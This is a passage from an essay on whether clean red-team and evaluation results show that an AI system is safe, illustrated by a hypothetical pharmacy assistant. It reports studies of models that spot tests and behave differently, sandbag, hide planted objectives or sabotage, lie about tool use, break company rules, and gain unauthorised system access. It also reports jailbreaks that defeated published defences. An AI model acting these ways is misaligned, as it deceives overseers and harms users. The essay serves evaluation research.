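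A third method needs only the model's answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. They might find the worst 10% of prompts, search near those prompts for the worst 10% of that group, and then find that 5% of this last group cross the threshold. The probability of the event is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05%, and they can estimate it with as few as 200 prompts. They tested the method on answers that were far too long or repetitive, not on dangerous advice. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they say the results don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

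### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make test conversations realistic by reusing real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write its own. They then count how often the new replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what a tool did. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

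Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

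This method partly avoids the blind spot, as a trial period with real customers does, but it would probably miss a rare attack such as the letter with hidden instructions. Old conversations also reveal little about a new feature such as uploads. OpenAI's study left out conversations with attached files for technical reasons.

Sample size also remains a problem. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

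### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use. A model that recognised tests and behaved better in them could pass any number and still be unsafe.

Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or a real conversation. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" often gave the tests away.

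A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, asked two versions of Claude after an interaction whether it had been a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who only searched transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six models, researchers used the models' internal activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, though not perfectly.

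Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

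There is some evidence that newer models do change their behaviour when told they are being tested. The online post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

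Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its score in opposite directions. A clean result from tests like these could therefore understate a model's safety if the model misinterpreted what the testers wanted.

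The worrying case for a safety argument is an unsafe model that behaves well only in tests. If the developers think an unsafe assistant has a 10% chance of doing this, the likelihood ratio from a clean result can't fall below 0.1, for the same reason as with the blind spot. Kaur uses information theory to argue similarly that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it suspects a test, combining many tests can't reveal more than that strategy does.

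Making tests more realistic can lower the 10%. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by the test environment. The assistant's suspicion matters less if the same odd request from a real customer would also raise it, and more if it comes from clues that appear only in the test environment.

The pharmacy could look for such clues by mixing 50 test conversations with 50 real ones and asking another model to tell them apart. If the model succeeded because every test patient had a full name and made one tidy request, the developers would know what to fix. If it did no better than chance, they would have some reassurance, although the assistant might still detect a difference that the other model had missed.

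## Measuring a campaign's detection rate with known flaws

A clean result is good evidence only if the campaign would probably have found a dangerous flaw had there been one. That probability is the campaign's detection rate. Developers can estimate it by putting known flaws into a system, running the campaign without telling the testers what the flaws are, and counting how many the testers report.

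Full attempt coverage doesn't guarantee a high detection rate, because a planted flaw also counts as missed if the attacks are too weak to trigger it or the judge passes a dangerous answer.

### Mutation testing

Software testers have planted faults in programs for decades. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) credit DeMillo and colleagues and Hamlet with the idea of judging a test suite using mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain one planted fault. Their own tool made a mutant wherever it could alter a constant, swap one operator for another, reverse a decision or delete a statement.

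No test can detect a mutant that behaves exactly like the original. If a pharmacy program counts refills in whole numbers, changing `refills <= 3` to `refills < 4` makes no difference. Testers leave these equivalent mutants out of the total:

Mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

No program can identify every equivalent mutant, so testers have to approximate. Andrews and his co-authors treated a mutant as equivalent if none of the tests in a large pool detected it. The score also depends on whether the total includes mutants in code the tests never ran. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) gives a score that is 26% with those mutants included and 41% without them.

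Groce and colleagues describe two assumptions that mutation testing relies on. The first is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults are usually small. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests able to detect simple faults will usually detect complicated ones too. Groce and colleagues find the evidence for both assumptions interesting but incomplete.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) was the largest early test of the coupling effect. It compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to mutants from the usual tools, 10% needed new or stronger kinds of mutation, and 17% were not coupled to any mutants. A test suite's mutant detection also correlated with its detection of real faults more strongly than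 statement coverage did. However, *Oracles That Cannot Fail* cites a later study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found only a weak link between mutation scores and the detection of real faults among suites of the same size.

A mutation score is therefore a reasonable measure of how well a suite detects small coding errors, but not of how well it detects omissions such as the missing check for duplicate refills.

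### Twenty planted flaws in the pharmacy assistant

The pharmacy's developers ran a test of this kind when they used ten faulty copies to qualify their test generator. But they took both the flaws and the conversations from the same list of hazards, so the result can't show how often the campaign would find a hazard missing from that list.

For a fairer test, the chain asks a pharmacist and a security specialist who haven't seen the list to make 20 copies of the assistant, each with one flaw. The red team runs its usual campaign on every copy and finds 16 of the flaws, a detection rate of 80%. With only 20 flaws, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 56% to 94%. If the team had found 160 out of 200, the interval would be about 74% to 85%.

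The team then runs the same campaign on the real assistant and finds nothing. Suppose the developers had estimated a 30% chance of this kind of flaw. Out of 100 assistants like theirs, 30 would have such a flaw, and the campaign would find it in 24 and miss it in six. The other 70 have no such flaw and would pass. Six of the 76 assistants that pass would therefore be flawed, so the chance of a flaw falls from 30% to about 8%.

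If *p* is the chance of a flaw before the campaign and *d* is the detection rate, the general formula is:

Chance of a flaw after a clean result = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The table uses the same starting chance of 30%:

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 26% |
| 56% | 16% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 94% | 2.5% |

A clean result from a campaign that finds only a fifth of planted flaws barely changes the developers' estimate, however many conversations the campaign includes. The final estimate also depends on the starting one. Developers who began at 60% would still be at 23% after a clean result from a campaign that finds 80% of planted flaws.

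The formula assumes that the campaign never reports a failure in a sound assistant. If it raised a false alarm for half of the 70 sound assistants, only 35 would pass. Six of the 41 clean results would then come from flawed assistants, or about 15%. The red team should therefore also run its campaign on some unaltered copies without knowing which they are. Someone has to check any failure it reports in those copies, because the real assistant may have flaws that nobody planted.

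An overall detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of flaw. Suppose 12 of the 20 planted flaws matched hazards on the developers' list. If the campaign found all 12, it found only four of the other eight. The 80% would then combine a rate of 100% for listed hazards with a rate of 50% for the rest, and a different mix of planted flaws would have given a different overall rate.

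### Models with hidden behaviours

A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. The name comes from the animals used in laboratories. In an auditing game, one team trains such a model and another tries to work out what is wrong with it. In a 2025 game at Anthropic, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its training rewarded it.

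People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published a few months later, describes an agent that solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

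Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person still had to review the transcripts. With only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. A third agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named in advance, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed, but writing a test for a named problem is generally easier than finding an unnamed one.

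The main experiment so far, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. These included flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to admit it produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

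With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Some of the extra tools changed how it could prompt the model. It could dictate the first words of a reply, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue outside the chat format. These tools helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
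| --- | --- |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of a reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The summaries from Petri, the open-source auditing tool, made the agent slightly worse overall. The agent identified a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in only 37 runs with the summaries and 60 without them. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. The experiment used Petri's first version with its default seed instructions, so the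 result is a poor guide to how the current version performs with seeds written for a particular system.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then undergone training that penalised confessions.

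These figures probably overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, because it knew that every model had a planted behaviour and it had ten guesses. The set contained no unaltered models, so the experiment also couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

Two blind tests did include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly. The automated report and scores alone were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had usually flagged the relevant transcripts, but averaging thousands of scores hid the evidence.

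Concealed flaws were much harder to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game with three harmless models and two trained to underperform on certain tests (sandbagging). The team that trained them also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having accused one sandbagger and all three harmless models and cleared the other sandbagger. When they were allowed to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say the game was too small to estimate a detection rate.

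### Four hundred attacks on one server

A single run of an AI tester can be a poor guide to what it will usually find. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) measured this variation by having four models each attack the same deliberately insecure server 100 times. The server had three known flaws: a web shop with an exposed database, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server open to anyone. The file server held a document containing login details.

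| Model | Found all three | Database | Weak password | File server | Reused login details it had found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 92% | 92% | 85% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 69% | 63% | 61% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 69% | 83% | 98% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25% | 44% | 42% | 79% | 57% |

Gemini was the most reliable, but it never tried to log in remotely with the login details from the file server. It read the document containing them in only 2% of runs. This didn't hurt its score, because it could find all three flaws without them. If the server had a fourth flaw that an attacker could reach only by reusing a password, Gemini might well have missed it every time.

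Repeating a campaign helps with flaws that it sometimes finds. If Qwen has a 25% chance of finding all three flaws in one run, it has a 76% chance of doing so at least once in five independent runs. But repetition does little for a route that a model almost never takes, so a team that wanted to cover password reuse would do better to add a different model than to run Gemini another 100 times.

The comparison between models has several problems. An outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and every other Claude run found all three flaws. Qwen was given its full history of commands and results, while the other three were given only about the last five exchanges, so differences in password reuse may partly reflect the set-up. Claude also ran at a higher temperature. All four models are well behind today's best, and their instructions specified the kinds of attack to try. The percentages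 are therefore weak evidence about current AI attackers, but they show why a detection rate should come from many runs.

### Twelve defences that later failed

Published defences provide a check that doesn't require planted flaws. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. New attacks that were adapted to each defence and given plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

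The defences had been weak all along, and most of the original evaluations had barely detected the weakness. A clean result from a campaign like that would barely change the pharmacy's 30%. Red-teamers now generally accept that attackers need to adapt. *AutoPI* calls this the central lesson of the past two years about measuring robustness. It cites a separate study in which adaptive attackers with access to the models' internals succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences tested.

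Nasr and his co-authors chose the 12 defences to represent a range of techniques, so the results don't give a failure rate for defences in general. The attackers also had far more resources than most real attackers would have. But the comparison is useful because nobody planted these weaknesses.

A red team could use defences like these to measure its own detection rate. It would run its normal campaign against several that other people had already broken, without reading how they did it, and count how many it could break. This would work less well if the attacking model had learned about the successful attacks in training.

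### Whether planted flaws are easier to find

The main objection to this method is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. If so, a campaign could find 80% of the planted flaws but a much smaller share of the natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They planted each behaviour by training the model on a narrow set of examples, which changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity. A flaw that arose gradually in ordinary training might leave fainter traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also evaluates tools on planted behaviours, says it is unclear whether the results carry over to natural ones.

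The best evidence for the objection comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with tools that examine a model's activations, including a second model that describes the activations in words.

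That tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained with the researchers' main methods, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. When the researchers worked the quirk into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, the rate was 10.8%. Detection rates could therefore differ widely for the same quirk at about the same strength.

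These models had about a billion parameters, and the tools needed access to their internals. The pharmacy's red team sees only text, so how often a flaw appears probably matters more to it. A copy of the assistant with its refill check removed will fail every relevant conversation, while a natural flaw might appear only with an unusual wording. A campaign of 100 independent conversations about a hazard is certain to trigger a flaw that appears every time, but has only an 18% chance of triggering one that appears in 0.2% of conversations. The chain should therefore plant some flaws that appear rarely and report their detection rate separately.

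Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Andrews and colleagues studied a European Space Agency program with 38 real faults and seven smaller programs with hand-planted faults meant to be realistic. Faults generated by a tool were about as hard to detect as the real faults, but the hand-planted faults were harder. The evidence is limited because only one program had real faults. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a flaw someone has deliberately trained a model to hide may be harder to find than one that arises by accident.

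A biased detection rate can still be useful if developers know the direction of the bias. If the pharmacy's planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, the 80% detection rate is too high, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result is more than 8%. If they are harder to find, that chance is less than 8%. A campaign that misses most of the easy flaws has failed, regardless of how it would have done on natural ones.

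When developers don't know the direction, they can plant flaws in several ways and report the range of detection rates. Szablewski and colleagues recommend doing this and including models that learned by imitation, because those take few resources to make and are hard to examine. Developers can't assume that a given method will always make flaws harder to find. Adding unrelated training data, for example, lowered the detection rate in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

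They should also check that the planted flaw is the only important change. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends comparing each altered model with the original to confirm that it has kept its general abilities, a check that earlier studies rarely reported. If a copy of the pharmacy assistant had become worse at everything, the red team might notice something wrong without finding the planted flaw.

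The pharmacy could also use real flaws from the past. Just and colleagues created their faulty programs by undoing developers' fixes, and the pharmacy could do the same. If a customer reveals the duplicate-refill problem during a trial, the developers can fix it but keep the unfixed version for a new red team that hasn't heard about the problem. Past flaws are limited to those somebody found, so they probably leave out the hardest to find, but they include mistakes that the people planting flaws might never have thought of.

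## Whether a safety case should require separate coverage criteria

A measured detection rate is one of several things the pharmacy chain needs before its safety case can cite 1,000 passes as a reason to launch. The full argument has five claims:

1. **The tool worked.** The generator wrote the conversations that its requirements describe.
2. **The list was justified.** The developers have good reasons to think their hazard list includes the hazards that matter.
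3. **The campaign covered the list.** Every hazard received a stated amount of effort, in the conditions customers will meet.
4. **The campaign would have found such flaws.** The attacks were strong enough to trigger them, and the judge would have noticed.
5. **The remainder is named.** The safety case states what nobody tested and why the chain accepts that risk.

Qualifying the generator under DO-330 supports the first claim. It helps only a little with the second, because reviewing the generator's requirements wouldn't reveal a hazard that the old process also missed. The other three claims need separate evidence.

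Each of the pharmacy's mistakes so far undermines a different claim. Leaving duplicate refills off the list undermines the second claim. Pairing warfarin with aspirin in all 100 interaction tests undermines the third, and a judge that passes dangerous answers undermines the fourth. If the developers know they haven't tested uploaded letters and don't mention it, the fifth claim fails too.

A weak list limits the value of strong attacks. Suppose again that the developers start with a 30% chance of a dangerous flaw, and that the campaign can find only flaws of a kind on its list. The overall detection rate is then the chance that a flaw is of a listed kind, multiplied by the detection rate for listed kinds:

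| Chance that a flaw is of a listed kind | Detection rate for listed kinds | Overall detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 70% | 80% | 56% | 16% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 11% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 11% |

Starting from the second row, making the attacks find every flaw of the listed kinds helps about as much as raising the share of flaws that the list covers from 70% to 90%. The developers can estimate the detection rate for listed kinds by planting flaws of those kinds. The share that the list covers is harder to estimate, and most of the dispute over coverage criteria is about what to do when nobody knows it.

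### An assurance ledger for 456 customer-service runs

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proposes an "assurance ledger" to keep claims like these separate. It sorts every requirement into one of three groups. A requirement is *unaddressed* if no method in use could check it, *addressed but not established* if a method could check it but the evidence falls short, and *established* only if the evidence meets a standard chosen for that requirement.

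A safety case can require a guarantee for every run, a limit on the probability of failure, or a clean record on a named test suite. A clean record doesn't satisfy either of the other two standards. It also applies only to the version tested, because a new model, prompt or set of tools can change the system's behaviour.

Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs of a telecom support agent, which had attempted each of 114 tasks four times. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Huang added checking methods one at a time:

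| Method added | What it looks for | Total runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The benchmark's own scoring | A wrong final outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Breaches of 19 company rules | 391 |
| Support checker | Actions that the agent's own readings don't justify | 401 |
| Warning monitor | Early signs that a run will fail | 407 |

The agent also broke a twentieth rule, about formatting, in 452 of the runs, but Huang left that rule out of these totals.

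One rule forbids restoring a customer's phone line after the agent has seen that the contract has ended. In 32 runs, the agent saw that the contract had ended, and in 30 of them it restored the line. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes, so a developer who looked only at its scores would have missed most of the breaches.

None of the four methods flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang does not count those runs as compliant. Each method checks only for its own kind of failure, so a run that failed in some other way would pass all four. To learn more about the 49 runs, someone would have to audit them independently or build a checker for another kind of failure.

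A requirement can give false assurance even if the agent never breaks it. Another rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling a top-up. It applied in 181 runs, and the agent followed it every time. But in one of those runs, the agent read that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then charged $2 for another gigabyte. The rule's wording didn't cover the harm it was presumably meant to prevent.

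Huang also shows why a low rate of detected failures doesn't limit the rate of actual ones. Let V be a violation, F a failure that the scoring detects, and B a violation that the scoring passes. Then:

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(B)

The pharmacy's 1,000 clean conversations put a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on P(F). The chain still needs a bound on P(B). If a pharmacist read 300 randomly chosen passes and found nothing dangerous, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on P(B). The bound on all violations would then be 1.3%. Confidence in that total would be at least 90%, rather than 95%, because either bound could be wrong.

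A second automated judge might not provide the missing number. Huang trained the warning monitor on the benchmark's scores, and it learned to repeat the benchmark's judgements, including its omissions. It flagged 161 of the benchmark's 231 failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations.

Some hazards don't need this kind of evidence. A program that blocks every restoration after a contract has ended would guarantee that the rule is followed, provided that every request passes through it and the agent's records are kept. The pharmacy could also use ordinary code to block early refills of controlled drugs, and its safety case would then rely less on test conversations for that hazard.

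The experiment covers one set of tasks and one outdated model, and Huang used simplified versions of several methods. Its numbers are a poor guide to how often agents fail today, but the accounting doesn't depend on them.

### Outside reviews of two developers' safety arguments

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't intend. DeepMind argued that causing such harm would require both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. It tested for these abilities and argued that the model didn't have both.

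Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case for a model's inability to scheme. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the ability to scheme in deployment. The support for the second claim was weak partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose.

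The reviewers also looked for routes to severe harm that DeepMind's argument left out. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither event involved stealth. The CrowdStrike losses exceed the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, though Knight Capital's loss does not. These examples concern the second claim, because even perfect tests for stealth would miss a route that doesn't require it.

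Safety engineers call a doubt that could overturn an argument a defeater. DeepMind had listed several but said its case would still hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. In their view, a developer can't accept the residual risk while such doubts remain unresolved. If the pharmacy wrote "uploads not tested", it would also have to estimate the risk and give a reason for accepting it, or turn uploads off, to satisfy the fifth claim.

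The reviewers judged DeepMind's document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They also praised the document as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, which made their criticisms possible.

Several of the five claims would fit into Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of its numbered claims, that "threat modeling is sufficient", roughly corresponds to justifying the list. The report also states as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

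METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's risk report that the risk from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that low risk was the best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

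That last doubt concerns the fourth claim. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

METR has judged conclusions separately from the arguments for them in other reviews too. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low. After seeing much more non-public data, METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

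A campaign can also have poor coverage because someone overlooks part of the material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search, which relied on AI agents, found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

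The search never examined those transcripts, so a better judge wouldn't have helped. Comparing the transcripts searched with a full inventory could have revealed the gap. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 40% to 100%. The test also wasn't blind, since Anthropic already knew about all four.

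### What the EU code and other guidance ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the AI Act. The European Commission says its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The developer must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and reduce them if they aren't.

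CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must write scenarios showing how each identified risk could materialise and run state-of-the-art evaluations for each risk, for example by red-teaming. This is a form of requirements coverage. Every identified risk must be tested, but one evaluation per risk could still leave many languages and attack techniques untried.

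The code also addresses testing effort. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 requires developers to use methods that draw out a model's full abilities, reduce the chance that it deceives its testers, and match the capabilities of people who might misuse it. Under that rule, a developer would struggle to defend fifty clumsy attempts by a weak attacker, even if they produced a high coverage percentage.

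The code often refers to the "state of the art" instead of specifying fixed methods, so its requirements can expand as practice improves. If leading developers began to publish attempt coverage and detection rates, a regulator could reasonably ask why another developer hadn't measured them.

The code does not apply to the pharmacy chain, because the chapter covers models and not the systems that other companies build with them. Under the chapter, model developers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may integrate their models into. The pharmacy's supplier could foresee that customers will connect its model to ordering systems, but it could hardly be expected to know how this pharmacy's system handles brand names.

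*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes guidance for regulated products from the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization, and emerging standards for managing AI risk. These set out what developers must demonstrate but not how to test a language model.

Zhou offers six categories of risk to fill the gap, based on research, guidance and experience with a clinical software product. One, which the pharmacy had overlooked, is that an assistant can pass its tests and then get worse when the supplier updates the model. But even a well-sourced list can fit a particular system poorly. These categories mostly concern answers and data, so none of them points directly to a duplicate order.

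The 2023 US executive order directed federal agencies to write guidance on red-teaming, and the standards institute NIST asked the public what the guidance should contain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then, Feffer and colleagues had analysed the public comments and concluded that talk of red-teaming reassured regulators more than it offered them a concrete solution. They also listed questions for organisers, such as why the team chose one vulnerability over others, what resources and instructions it had, and what would count as success. The answers would supply much of the evidence for the second and third claims.

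### Requiring coverage criteria first

Aviation provides the best case for a requirement, because DO-178C demands a separate coverage measurement even when a qualified generator's tests all pass.

A requirement like this also limits what developers can claim after they see the results. If nobody sets criteria beforehand, the pharmacy can run whatever conversations are convenient, find no failures and then describe the campaign as thorough. Setting the list and the minimum effort first lets a reviewer see the gaps.

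The pharmacy would measure coverage against a list it wrote itself, but it can check that list by having two groups write lists separately and comparing them, just as aviation engineers compare the requirements with the code.

Suppose pharmacists list 14 hazards and security testers independently list ten, with seven on both lists. The security testers found half of the pharmacists' hazards, which suggests that their ten are about half of all the hazards. The estimated total is therefore 14 × 10 / 7 = 20. The two lists together contain 17 hazards, so about three are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both.

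This calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to think of. In practice, both groups will tend to think of the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. Even so, if the estimate shows a large gap, the developers know their list isn't ready.

### Giving red-teaming no credit for finding nothing

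Some security specialists would object to using a red team as evidence of safety. Feffer and colleagues cite an argument from 2000 that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one can make people less willing to share information about vulnerabilities. It can also give the pharmacy chain a reason to hire a weak red team if a clean result helps it launch, whereas the chain would have a reason to hire the best team it can if only the flaws found had any value.

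Barrett and colleagues provide further support for this position in the case of severe harms. They argue that behavioural tests alone can't justify a highly critical deployment of a system whose workings nobody understands. Reducing the chance of a catastrophic flaw from 30% to 8% would be real progress, but few people would consider 8% acceptable.

Giving a clean result no credit would still discard information. A clean result from a campaign that finds 80% of realistic planted flaws is useful evidence for the pharmacy, and 8% might be tolerable if a pharmacist also approves every order. The rule would also be hard to follow, because developers who launch after a campaign finds nothing are relying on that result even if they leave it out of the safety case. Outsiders can examine that reasoning only if the developers write it down.

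### Relying on statistical evidence alone

Kaur's calculations show how much a clean run should change the odds that the assistant is safe, but nobody can convert a coverage figure such as "100% of 120 pairs at 50 attempts each" into a probability that it is safe.

A supporter of this approach could even argue that separate coverage criteria are redundant. If the campaign neglects uploaded documents, it will miss the flaws planted there, and its detection rate will fall. The rate therefore already reflects poor coverage, along with weak attacks and lenient judges.

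This works only if some of the flaws are planted in the neglected areas, and a team that has forgotten about uploads won't plant any there. A detection rate depends on a list of flaws just as coverage depends on a list of hazards, so reviewers need to see both lists.

The statistical approach shows that coverage criteria aren't always necessary. Suppose the pharmacy replays 1,000 conversations chosen at random from a trial with real customers, and a pharmacist finds no dangerous result in any of them. The rule of three bounds the failure rate among customers like those in the trial. The bound covers duplicate refills and every other hazard nobody listed, because the developers didn't choose what to test.

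This is a counterexample to the strict form of the thesis, that a clean result counts only with a coverage measure. But a random sample, like OpenAI's replayed conversations, reveals little about rare attacks or new features. Coverage criteria matter most when a person or a generator chooses the tests, as in nearly every red-team campaign.

### Rejecting coverage figures

Critics of coverage figures have good evidence that people misuse them. A generator can fill every cell in a grid with weak conversations, and the tests generated for MC/DC on the avionics modules found fewer faults than random tests.

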